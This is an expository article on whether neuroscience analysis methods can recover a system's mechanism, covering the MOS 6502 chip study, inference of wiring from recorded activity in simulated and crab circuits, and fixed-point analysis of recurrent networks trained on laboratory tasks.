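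An adder illustrates such a standard. Someone who understands binary arithmetic can make an adder subtract by inverting every digit of the number to be subtracted and feeding in a carry of 1. With four digits, 5 − 3 becomes 0101 + 1100 + 1 = 10010, and dropping the extra digit on the left leaves 0010, or 2. The test clearly distinguishes this working understanding from a description such as a catalogue of the transistors' tuning curves, which would not show anyone how to make these changes.

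Gurushankar and Grover also prove that their general problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can solve every case of it. They rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can examine an arbitrary program and always decide whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Even unlimited access to a system's parts and rules would therefore not give neuroscientists an automatic method that works on every system. Understanding a particular chip or brain circuit may still be possible, and Gurushankar and Grover work through several simple networks that do have solutions.

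The objection to the standard therefore narrows the weak claim but does not refute it. The analyses were not enough to explain how the chip computes, but they did identify some of its signals and connections. A study that needs only that information may be sound.

### Can anything recover the design?

Jonas and Kording's study lacked a positive control, a check that at least one method could succeed on the same data. They did not show that any method could find an adder or the instruction cycle in their recordings. The recordings covered only the start-up of three games, so they may have contained too little information for any analysis to succeed. In that case, the failures would not show that the methods were at fault.

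People can evidently get from the MOS 6502's wiring diagram to a detailed explanation of the chip, which serves as a positive control. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* presents what enthusiasts learned after extracting the circuit from photographs, including the part of the decoder that recognises instructions, the timing of data as it moves through the chip, and all 256 possible instruction codes. But the enthusiasts knew that they were looking at a processor and what processors generally contain, so their success doesn't show that an algorithm could do the same without that knowledge. Jonas and Kording gave their own algorithm an easier task than finding the registers, because they selected the region containing the registers before it sorted the transistors into groups.

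The main later study of the chip's activity is by Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They wanted to find out which transistors affect which others. The wiring diagram alone could not tell them, because it doesn't give the direction of cause and effect. They therefore forced one transistor at a time to a different value in the simulation and compared every other transistor with an undisturbed run over the next half of a clock cycle:

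effect of *i* on *j* = average of |*j* with *i* forced − *j* undisturbed|

If *j* differed in 6 of the 30 time steps, for example, the effect was 6/30 = 0.2. Wang and Kording counted any effect above zero as a causal link.

The effects changed from moment to moment. Forcing transistor 452 disturbed many others at one point in a game, but very few at other points. Transistor 134 affected no other transistor when tested, although it has working connections. This supports the suspicion that a method based on activity can miss a wired connection that is not in use.

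Wang and Kording then trained a neural network to recognise causal links from undisturbed recordings. It learned from labelled pairs among half of the transistors while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, and they tested it on pairs from the other half. They scored it by average precision, which depends on how the network ranks the pairs from most to least likely to be causal. At each true link, the precision is the share of pairs up to that point that are true links, and the score is the average of those shares. If there are two true links, ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

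| Method | *Donkey Kong* | *Pitfall* | *Space Invaders* |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

True links are rare. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were true links, so random guessing would score roughly 0.01. Granger causality does much better than guessing, but most of the pairs it ranks highly are still false. It looks far better on a more familiar score, which measures how often a method ranks a true link above a false one. On that score it gets 0.81 for *Donkey Kong* and 0.97 for the trained network. That score can be high even when there are many false alarms, because a small share of 36,000 pairs is still a large number. If a method finds 90 per cent of the 300 true links and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the other pairs, it will report 270 true links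 and 1,785 false ones.

The trained network is a partial positive control. It found many more of the links in the same recordings than Granger causality did, so a lack of information in the data can't fully explain Granger causality's low score. But the comparison used a simple version of Granger causality that tests two transistors at a time, and the conditional version that Jonas and Kording used on regional averages might do better.

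To succeed, though, the network had to learn from the correct answers for half of the chip. A neuroscientist who wanted to copy the approach would first need thousands of reliable cause-and-effect measurements from a similar enough system. A list of causal links is also only a better wiring diagram, and it doesn't show which transistors form a register or that the chip adds.

The chip has since become a standard test case, much as Jonas and Kording had hoped. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a survey of data for testing methods that infer causes, lists it among its benchmarks. In *The Giant Hippocampus* (July 2026), an argument for building AI from structurally different modules, Seol retells the 2017 results and blames the failure on the lack of a theory of which structures perform which computations. Jonas and Kording also thought better theories would have helped, and Seol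 adds no new test of the chip. Seol goes too far in saying that none of the patterns were computationally informative, since the read-write signal shows when the processor stores a result. Seol also expects Granger causality to have discovered the chip's functional blocks, but it could hardly have done so, because Jonas and Kording had already chosen the five regions to match known blocks.

Nobody seems to have recovered the registers, an adder or the instruction cycle from the chip's activity alone, though such work may have gone unnoticed. Without such a result as a control, it is uncertain whether better analyses of the 2017 recordings would have succeeded. The weak claim still holds because it covers only the analyses that Jonas and Kording ran. A claim that no analysis of activity could explain a processor would need much more support.

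### Readings that go beyond the chip

Jonas and Kording themselves mention evidence against the broadest version of the strong claim. Destroying a single cell can markedly change behaviour in simple animals, as with certain neurons in the roundworm or the H1 neuron in the fly. If a lesion method "works" when it finds parts that a behaviour depends on, it works on some nervous systems. To learn whether it can also lead to an explanation of how those systems compute, researchers need experiments on nervous systems or on closer stand-ins than a microprocessor, such as trained networks.

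Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, took the study to show that we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics. The study gives little support for this conclusion, because people can sometimes copy a system without understanding it. The Visual 6502 team's simulation, for example, reproduces the chip's behaviour by modelling each transistor, and its users don't need to know what an adder is.

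*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* uses the study to argue that lesions and brain recordings can't establish that the mind is the brain. It compares the mind to a program and calls the running code "the real 'agent'" behind a machine's behaviour. A lesion alone cannot settle that question, but the code in an Atari is a pattern of stored voltages, and the simulation draws *Donkey Kong* using only those stored values and the rules for the transistors. The neuroscientists' methods failed to reveal how the chip works, even though nothing outside the hardware was producing the game.

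## Inferring wiring from activity in simulated circuits

The Visual 6502 team could photograph their chip's wiring, but neuroscientists rarely have a wiring diagram for the circuit they record from. Tracing connections under a microscope or testing pairs of cells with electrodes is slow and expensive, and for many circuits it can't be done. Recording many cells at once is easier, so researchers have long tried to work out the connections from the recorded activity.

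Two cells can rise and fall together without being connected, for instance if a third cell drives both. A good method has to discount this correlation when the two cells' links to the third fully account for it. Conditional Granger causality is designed to do this, but on the simulated 6502 processor it still produced a false link inside the decoder. Researchers can count such errors in a simulated circuit because they know its actual wiring.

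### When covariance reveals the wiring

Explaining away works perfectly in one simple case. Let xᵢ be the difference between cell *i*'s activity and its average. Without input, xᵢ decays towards zero. Other cells and random noise push it up or down:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + noise

Here τ sets the speed of the decay and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from cell *j* to cell *i*. Suppose that the weights are symmetric, so that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and that every cell receives its own independent noise of the same strength. If *W* is the table of weights and *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the equations for all the cells become

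τ dx/dt = −(I − W)x + noise

The covariance matrix *C* records how strongly each pair of cells varies together, with each cell's own variance on the diagonal. Over a time τ, the decay and the connections reduce *C* at the rate (I − W)C + C(I − W). The noise adds a fixed amount *s* to each cell's variance and nothing to the covariance between cells. Once the network settles into a steady state, the two effects balance:

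(I − W)C + C(I − W) = sI

The solution is C = (s/2)(I − W)⁻¹, because each term on the left then equals (s/2)I. Turning this round gives

C⁻¹ = (2/s)(I − W)

A researcher can therefore compute *C* from recordings, invert it and read off the wiring. The inverse has a zero wherever two cells have no connection.

Take three cells in a chain, 1–2–3, with a weight *w* on both connections and no connection between 1 and 3. The rows of I − W are (1, −w, 0), (−w, 1, −w) and (0, −w, 1). Inverting this matrix gives the correlations:

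correlation of 1 and 2 = w / √(1 − w²)

correlation of 1 and 3 = w² / (1 − w²)

The weight must stay below about 0.707, because above that the feedback makes the activity grow without limit. The table also gives the partial correlations, which measure how strongly two cells still correlate after a linear correction for the third. They come directly from the inverse covariance.

| Pair | Measure | w = 0.4 | w = 0.7 |
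|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (connected) | correlation | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 3 (unconnected) | correlation | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 2 (connected) | partial correlation | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 3 (unconnected) | partial correlation | 0 | 0 |

In the strong chain, correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 are hard to tell apart, so anyone using only the ordinary correlations would probably draw a triangle. The partial correlation correctly identifies the chain at both strengths. The correlation between 1 and 3 is exactly the product of their correlations with 2, as expected if everything they share passes through 2.

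### What the derivation takes for granted

Real connections usually run one way, but the inverse covariance can't show their direction. *Dynamical differential covariance recovers directional network structure in multiscale neural systems* (2022) makes this point about partial covariance, which is the same from *i* to *j* as from *j* to *i*. A hundred cells have 9,900 possible one-way connections to infer, but their covariance matrix contains only 5,050 different numbers.

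Timing can supply the rest. If each cell's next value is a weighted sum of all the current values plus fresh noise, then

W = C₁C₀⁻¹

where C₀ is the ordinary covariance matrix and C₁ is the covariance between the next values and the current ones. This formula doesn't need symmetric weights. Granger causality uses the past in a similar way.

Theorists have extended the link between correlations and wiring well beyond small linear examples. *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping* argues that, with a few exceptions, only one set of effective connections fits a given set of correlations, so researchers should in principle be able to find the real one. The argument assumes steady activity, inputs that behave like Gaussian noise, and outside signals that are independent between populations of cells. Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural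 networks*, examines a proposal that the covariance matrix of a large nonlinear network with random connections has the same form as that of a linear network with the same connections. If so, nonlinear cells may not by themselves be a serious obstacle to inferring wiring, at least when the wiring is random.

All these results tell a researcher what to do when the model is right. The zero for cells 1 and 3 in the strong chain depends on a very exact cancellation, and a small error in the model is enough to spoil it. Suppose that the recording equipment adds independent noise to each cell's signal, with a variance only 5 per cent as large as the signal's own, and that the researcher's model ignores it. The partial correlations become:

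| Pair | w = 0.4 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (connected) | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 (unconnected) | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The same oversight creates a substantial false connection in the strong chain but is harmless in the weak one. In the strong chain, cell 2 accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in cell 1. Any separate contribution from cell 3 has to be found in the remaining 4 per cent, and the equipment's noise is about that large. In the weak chain, 81 per cent remains. Recording for longer would not help, because these are already the values for unlimited data.

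### Rings with strong feedback

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found the same weakness in much more sophisticated methods. They simulated a ring of cells that all had the same pattern of connections. The pattern was shaped like a Mexican hat, with a peak for the nearest cells, a dip for those slightly further away, and no connections beyond that.

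Das and Fiete kept this pattern fixed and multiplied all the weights by a single number. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* describes three regimes. With weak connections, the ring behaves like a sensory circuit and mostly follows its input. With medium connections, it amplifies the input. With strong connections, it becomes a memory circuit, in which the cells sustain patterns of activity among themselves.

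Those patterns cause the trouble. In a strong ring, activity can gather into several bumps spaced around the circle. Cells in different bumps then fire together even though they are too far apart to be connected. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the strong chain, where a single pattern in which all three cells rise and fall together accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 58 per cent in the weak chain.

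Researchers have several methods for separating real connections from such shared patterns. Ising models, borrowed from the physics of magnets, treat each cell as on or off at each moment and fit a coupling to every pair. Logistic regression predicts each cell's activity from that of all the others, with a penalty that pushes weak connections to zero. Generalised linear models (GLMs) predict each cell's spikes from the recent spikes of every cell, and can also include a stimulus. All three model the cells jointly, so they can in principle avoid mistaking indirect correlations for connections.

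In the strongly connected rings, a wide range of methods still inferred connections between cells that were correlated but unconnected, even with unlimited data from every cell. Das and Fiete attribute the failure to model mismatch, meaning that the equations that generate the activity differ from those the method assumes. Mismatch is inevitable with a real brain because nobody knows its exact equations. The Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* summarizes the finding as "correlations hurt causation", which goes further than the usual warning that correlation is not causation.

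The wiring inferred from Das and Fiete's simulations was wrong even though every cell was recorded and the recordings were long. Better equipment therefore may not fix the errors that experimenters often blame on unrecorded cells or short recordings. Unrecorded cells do add to the errors. If nobody records cell 2 in the chain, no method can use it to explain the correlation between cells 1 and 3. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examines errors caused by unrecorded activity that changes slowly over time, and again finds them more severe in strongly coupled systems.

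*Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Yoon, 2025) later quantified the problem on a similar ring. Yoon simulated 100 cells for 8 minutes, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and recorded all of them. The study compared a GLM with a graph neural network, which represents each cell as a node and learns the strength of the links between cells while predicting the next spikes. The reconstruction error, after a correction for overall scale, is zero when the reconstruction is perfect.

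| Method | Error, cells that spike at a fixed threshold | Error, cells that spike at random |
|---|---|---|
| graph neural network | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| GLM | 0.244 | 0.238 |

Of the three established methods Yoon tried, the GLM came closest to the true wiring, but it still inferred links to distant cells. The graph network reduced the error by about three quarters. It also predicted spikes better, which fits the idea that a model closer to the true dynamics explains away more spurious correlations.

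The second column fits the mismatch explanation less well. A GLM assumes that cells spike at random, at a rate that depends on their inputs, which is roughly how the second kind of cell works. If mismatch fully explained the GLM's error, the GLM should have done clearly better there, yet its error barely changed. Some mismatch may remain, for example in how a cell turns its input into a firing rate, and 8 minutes of data is a limited amount. The graph network also had an advantage, because Yoon built in the assumption that connections are symmetric, which is true of this ring but false of most brain circuits. When Yoon applied the network to recordings from mouse cells that signal head direction, the inferred connections agreed with a leading theory of those cells. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the connections are correct, because the theory itself could be wrong.

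### Recording a network before it settles

Das and Fiete also propose a remedy, which is to record the network outside its usual state. The experimenter briefly suppresses all the cells with one crude signal, releases them, and records as activity builds up again. This does not require stimulating cells one by one or keeping track of a detailed pattern of stimulation.

The strong chain shows why this could work. If the experimenter silences all three cells and measures them a tenth of τ after releasing them, noise has begun to change each cell's activity independently and connected cells have started to influence each other. Little of that influence has had time to travel from cell 1 through cell 2 to cell 3. The correlation is about 0.07 for the connected pair, more than 20 times the 0.003 for the unconnected pair. In the steady state, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.96.

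This explains the claim by Das and Fiete, quoted by Medical Xpress, that simple correlations from enough out-of-equilibrium data could beat sophisticated methods applied to ordinary recordings. The experiment may need many repetitions. The random error in a correlation is roughly 1/√n after *n* repetitions, so the experimenter would have to silence the chain about 2,000 times before a correlation of 0.07 stood three standard errors above zero. Silencing is meant to address errors in the model of the circuit, but it would make measurement noise a bigger problem, because cell 1's variance just after the silence is about 140 times smaller than usual.

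Das and Fiete's 2019 preprint, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, mentions injecting strong noise as another possible remedy. Independent noise would break up the shared patterns that make cells hard to tell apart. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* reports that disturbing simulated circuits with stimulation improved their reconstruction, though in one realistic test the improvement was statistically significant for only three of six classes of connection.

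Disturbances are also a good way to check a fitted model. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested whether recurrent networks fitted to brain recordings could predict the results of experiments not used in the fitting, in which researchers switched cells on or off with light. The generic networks that most researchers use predicted the results poorly. Adding some biological structure, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions for both a simulated circuit and living mice. A model can therefore reproduce a circuit's ordinary activity and still be wrong about the effects of an intervention, as one would expect if some of its connections are false.

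### A crab circuit with one missing connection

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs is one of the few real circuits with known wiring. This group of nerve cells produces a steady rhythm in which three units, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in turn. Physiologists have measured the connections directly and found five of the six possible one-way connections among the three units. All five are inhibitory, and the connection from PY to PD is missing.

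An earlier study applied a linear form of Granger causality to this circuit and found three strong links, each running from one unit to the next in the firing order. These links describe the rhythm well, but they make a poor wiring diagram because they include a nonexistent connection from PY to PD and leave out three real ones. PY's activity helps predict when PD will fire because PD always fires next.

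Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity*, made two changes. They replaced the linear model of firing rates with a GLM, which gives the probability that a unit spikes at time *t*:

P(spike at t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

u = baseline + the summed effects of recent spikes, including the unit's own

If *u* is −3, for example, the probability is 4.7 per cent, and an inhibitory effect of −1 lowers it to 1.8 per cent. The unit's own past spikes account for much of the bursting, so the effects of the other units don't have to account for all of the rhythm. Gerhard and colleagues also measured strength differently, by adding up the effect of one unit's spike on another over time instead of measuring how much that effect improved prediction.

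Of the four combinations of model and measure tested on recordings from four animals, only the GLM with the new measure ranked PY to PD as the weakest link in every animal. The GLM with a Granger score didn't do so in any of them, and the linear model with the new measure did so in two. Random guessing would pick the right link out of six in all four animals once in 1,296 attempts, on average, if the animals were independent tests. They aren't quite independent, because a bias in the method could favour the right link every time.

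Gerhard and colleagues also checked the quality of each fitted model by having it generate new activity. The GLM kept up the rhythm for at least 500 seconds in nine runs out of ten, while the linear model began to diverge after two seconds. A model that cannot reproduce a circuit's activity fits it badly, so this test can reveal a bad model even when the wiring is unknown. The test is not enough on its own, because the GLM passed it and its Granger scores were still wrong.

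The reconstruction used prior knowledge. All six links were highly statistically significant, including the one that doesn't exist, so Gerhard and colleagues had to set a threshold to get a wiring diagram. They based it on the approximate number of connections they expected. Without that number, the method ranks the links but can't be used to separate the real ones from the false one. When the researchers chose their improvements, they also knew the correct wiring and that the earlier analysis had failed.

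The drug experiments are more persuasive because the researchers had physiological reasons to expect particular results. Picrotoxin blocks many of the circuit's inhibitory connections, and it weakened the five real links by 85 per cent on average. Caesium chloride blocks a current that normally helps cells recover from inhibition, so it should strengthen the effect of inhibition, and the inferred links did become much stronger. The missing link remained the weakest in both experiments.

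Caesium directly altered only the cells' response to the connections. An experimenter who treated the inferred strengths as a measurement of the wiring would still have reported that the connections themselves had changed.

The crab result is consistent with Das and Fiete's failures, because the crab circuit has only six possible links, against 9,900 in Yoon's ring, and the GLM captured its dynamics well. *Successful Reconstruction* calls this the first successful use of such an algorithm on a circuit with known connections.

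### A contest with a thousand simulated neurons

Most of the larger successes come from simulations. *First Connectomics Challenge* (2015) describes a public contest in 2014. The organisers simulated 1,000 neurons as they would appear in calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow. Entrants received only the brightness of each cell over time and had to rank the possible connections. The contest drew 143 entrants, and the 16 teams that reached the final round used methods ranging from plain correlation to deep learning.

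The winning method was essentially the inverse covariance derived above. Sutera, Joly and colleagues (2015) first processed the slow, noisy signals to find the peaks in each cell's activity, then calculated partial correlations (*Simple Connectome Inference from Partial Correlation Statistics in Calcium Imaging*). According to *KAGGLE (leaderboard results)*, the organisers reran the winning code and confirmed its score of 0.9416 for ranking true connections above false ones. The top four teams scored within about 0.002 of each other, so the contest is better evidence that the problem was solvable than that one method was best.

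A method can get a high score of this kind and still raise many false alarms, as with Granger causality's 0.81 on the chip. Getting the direction of connections wrong also hardly lowers the score. Partial correlation ranks both directions of a connection equally, but if 1 per cent of the possible connections are real, their reversed copies make up only about 1 per cent of the false pairs.

Outside the contest, Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger (2015), in *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons*, reconstructed connections in still larger simulated networks from their spikes. *Reconstructing neuronal circuitry from parallel spike trains* tuned a method to reduce its errors on simulated data, then applied it to recordings from a rat's hippocampus. The types of connection it found there agreed with other physiological evidence. This tuning is sensible, but the settings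 that minimise errors on simulated cells will only be right for the rat if the simulated cells are coupled like the rat's.

### From wiring to activity

Anatomists have now mapped every connection in some small brains and brain regions, so for those we can also ask the reverse question of whether we can predict the activity from the wiring.

Judging from the chain, the wiring alone won't be enough to predict a circuit's activity. Suppose an anatomist measures both connections and finds a weight of 0.4, but nobody knows the cells' gain, the factor by which each cell multiplies its inputs. If the gain is 1, the chain behaves like the weak one above. If it is 1.75, the effective weight is 1.75 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the same wiring behaves like the strong chain. With τ at 10 milliseconds, a disturbance shared by all three cells fades with a time constant of 23 milliseconds when the gain is 1 and about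 one second when it is 1.75, which is slow enough that the circuit could serve as a short-term memory.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a general theory of this problem and uses pairs of simulated networks. A "teacher" network stands in for the brain, and its activity is the ground truth. A "student" network has exactly the same connections but different cell and synapse properties, because a wiring diagram leaves those uncertain. The researchers then train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

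In work with teacher and student networks, the wiring was often not enough to determine the activity, even when the networks performed a specific task. Several quite different patterns of activity fit the same wiring diagram, so the student's dynamics are not identifiable from the connections alone. But *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes in a summary of this work that recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity.

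Recordings from a few cells can reveal a lot about the others. In the chain, a correlation of 0.98 between cells 1 and 2 implies an effective weight of 0.7 and therefore a gain of 1.75. That gain determines how cell 3 behaves, so the experimenter doesn't need to record cell 3. The calculation is easy because all three cells share one unknown gain. If each cell had its own gain, the experimenter would need more measurements, but every recorded cell would still carry some information about the cells that drive it.

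A model of the fly's visual system produced a similar result for a real brain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* combined a detailed wiring diagram with cells whose properties the researchers set at random. The wiring alone was enough to predict whether different cell types prefer light or dark, but not which direction of motion the motion-sensitive cells prefer. Predicting the preferred direction also required training the model on a visual task. The detailed wiring still mattered, because models that specified only which cell types connect to which made poor predictions even after training.

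Wiring and a task were enough to predict activity well in the fly, but often not in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations. One likely reason is that cells of the same type share their properties in the fly model. With only 734 free parameters for about 45,000 cells, the model has far fewer ways to fit the task and still get the activity wrong.

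## Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

Training on a visual task supplied some of what the fly's wiring diagram left out. Many neuroscientists use no wiring diagram and only train a recurrent network on a task that laboratories give animals, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. The network's units feed back on one another, so its state depends on past inputs and it can store a memory or add up evidence over time. The neuroscientists then work out how the trained network solves the task and look for signs of the same mechanism in recordings from animals.

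Sussillo and Barak point out in *Opening the Black Box* (2012) that training specifies what a network should do but not how. A newly trained network is therefore not yet a known system. They developed a widely used method for working out how such a network does its task.

### Finding where a network comes to rest

Let *h* be the network's state, a list of the activities of all its units. At every step the network computes a new state, F(h), from the old one and any input. The method looks for fixed points, which are states that the network maps to themselves, because its behaviour near them is approximately linear and so easy to analyse. For a network that moves in steps, it works like this:

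1. Run the network on its task and save many of the states it passes through.
2. Hold the input constant. Starting from each saved state, adjust *h* to make q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|² as small as possible. This is half the squared distance that the network would move in its next step, so it is zero only at a fixed point.
3. Keep the states where *q* is zero or tiny. If *q* is tiny, the state is a slow point, where the network moves too slowly to matter during the task.
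4. Near each of these points, replace the network with a linear approximation. At a fixed point, a small deviation δ becomes about Jδ one step later. The entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in unit *i* per unit of change in unit *j*.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of *J*. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of activity that one step multiplies by λ.

Sussillo and Barak formulated the method for continuous time, where F is the rate of change and the quantity to minimise is *q* = ½|F|². Minimising *q* finds points that an experimenter would miss by letting the network run, because a running network settles only at stable fixed points.

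The eigenvalues show how long the network can hold on to a pattern:

| Eigenvalue | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A pattern with an eigenvalue λ just below 1 shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size in roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps. By that measure, a memory lasts about 100 steps with an eigenvalue of 0.99 and about 10 with an eigenvalue of 0.9. Patterns with an eigenvalue above 1 grow, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes activity oscillate.

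A single unit can illustrate the method. Suppose its next activity is tanh(2h + input), where h is its current activity and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Without input, the unit has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The eigenvalue at each point is the slope of the function there, which is 0.17 at the outer points and 2 at the middle one, so the outer points are stable and the middle one is unstable.

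This unit can store one bit. If it rests at −0.96, an input pulse of 3 takes it to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96. A pulse of 1 takes it only to −0.72, and it returns to −0.96. The unstable point is the threshold between the two stored values.

### Three switches in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three binary digits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to show the sign of that input's latest pulse, regardless of the other two inputs.

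They started the search from 600 saved states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three digits. Sixteen were saddles, which attract the network from every direction except one. Along that direction, the network moves away towards one memory or another, as the single unit does from zero. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

To check that saddles control the switching, Sussillo and Barak picked one transition and varied the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. With larger pulses, the network came closer to a saddle, until the pulse was large enough to switch it to the other memory. This is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because they changed the input and saw the result that the explanation predicts.

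The network also had extra saddles that its trainers had not designed. The eight memories form the corners of a cube, so 12 saddles, one for each edge, would be enough to switch any one digit. The network had 16, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Lindsay argues that finding an unexpected mechanism is a much better demonstration of a method than finding a known answer.

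In another test, a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. It stored the two values on a nearly flat sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear approximations around those points. The replacement was more accurate at storing a new value (mean squared error 0.0067) than at moving the older value into second place (0.074), so the linear approximations explain the first operation better.

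Sussillo and Barak deliberately kept their tasks simple and said it remained to be seen whether the method would help with harder ones.

### Motion or colour

The best-known use of the method is in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Monkeys saw a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets.

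The recordings showed that both motion and colour affected the activity of cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, whichever one the monkey had to report. However, mainly the relevant one influenced its choice. The brain therefore seemed to select the relevant evidence within the prefrontal cortex, rather than block the irrelevant evidence before it got there.

Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar problem, with two noisy streams of evidence and a context signal indicating which stream was relevant. Fixed-point analysis showed that in each context the network had a line attractor, a row of fixed or very slow points along which it could store the evidence so far. Both streams pushed the network off this line. It returned to a different place on the line after a push from the relevant stream, but to about where it had started after a push from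 the irrelevant one.

A simplified version has three signals: choice, motion and colour. At each step the motion and colour signals halve. In the motion context, the choice signal also increases by half the motion signal. In the colour context, it increases by half the colour signal instead. A motion pulse of 1 then has these effects:

| Steps after the pulse | Motion signal | Choice, motion context | Choice, colour context |
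|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |
| many | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The motion signal is the same in both contexts, and only its effect on the choice differs. An experimenter who recorded the signal would correctly conclude that motion information enters the network even when it is irrelevant.

The network can do this without changing its weights. A tanh unit passes on small signals almost in full when its input is near zero, but at only 7 per cent of their size when the context signal pushes its input to 2. The context can therefore open some routes through the network and nearly close others.

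The general rule is

lasting change in choice = l · b

where *b* is the pattern that the evidence adds to the network and *l* is the "selection vector", which gives the weight of each signal in the final choice. With the signals in the order choice, motion, colour, *l* is (1, 1, 0) in the motion context and (1, 0, 1) in the colour context. A motion pulse is (0, 1, 0), so it changes the choice by 1 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context.

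The rule also allows the context to leave *l* unchanged and change *b* instead, by altering the evidence before it arrives. The recordings appear to rule out a complete block on the irrelevant evidence, but not a smaller adjustment.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) later tested this possibility in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. They fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys and found two mechanisms that accounted for the data equally well. In one, the context changed the recurrent dynamics, which briefly amplified the inputs, while in the other, the context subtly changed the inputs.

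The 2013 analysis remains a good explanation of the trained network. It also showed that a recurrent circuit can select evidence internally, which was far from obvious. But the prefrontal recordings do not establish that the monkeys select evidence that way. The models with adjusted inputs imply particular effects of attention in the sensory areas that feed the prefrontal cortex, so recordings from those areas could help decide between the two explanations.

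### Different shapes, similar fixed points

A trained network's mechanism could depend on arbitrary choices by the person who built it. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four network architectures, two activation functions (rules that turn a unit's input into its activity), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, producing 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-digit memory, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and a version of Mante's task.

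Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks in two ways. The first, canonical correlation analysis, finds combinations of one network's signals that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of another's, then averages the correlations. It compares the geometry of the networks' representations, the patterns of activity that the same inputs produce. The second used fixed points. For the memory task, they nudged each network away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went, which mapped the routes between the points.

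The networks clustered by architecture and activation function on the first measure but were much more alike on the second. On the memory task, all the architectures produced very similar maps.

The two measures can disagree because correlation analysis also counts activity that doesn't affect the output. Suppose two networks each have two equally strong signals. One signal carries the answer and is identical in both networks, while the other has no effect on the output and is unrelated between them. The two correlations are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5, even though the networks compute the answer in the same way.

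Untrained networks served as a control. On Mante's task, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function could be more similar, by canonical correlation, than two trained networks with different activation functions. Because a network that can't do the task could score as a better match than one that can, such scores can mislead researchers who use them to choose between models of the brain.

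The fixed points did not agree completely. On Mante's task, the maps still clustered by activation function. The simplest architecture stored the evidence in a single pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, while more elaborate ones spread it over many patterns with eigenvalues near 1. The comparison also required networks to have the same number of fixed points. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks without the usual number (fewer than 10 per cent), so the reported similarity leaves out some of the networks most likely to differ.

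### How many solutions a task allows

Other researchers have looked for variety and found more of it. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a wide range of solutions to each of several tasks and sorted them into a handful of types. Some differences appeared only under conditions outside the networks' training. For example, a memory with an eigenvalue of 1 keeps its full value at every step. One with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 90 per cent after 10 steps, which makes the two hard to tell apart, but only 5 per cent after 300 steps.

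*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several structurally different solutions to one task, even among networks trained with the same error measure. Some features recurred. In most runs, for example, the units that produced the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others. A researcher who trains only one network can't tell which features recur and which are accidents of that run.

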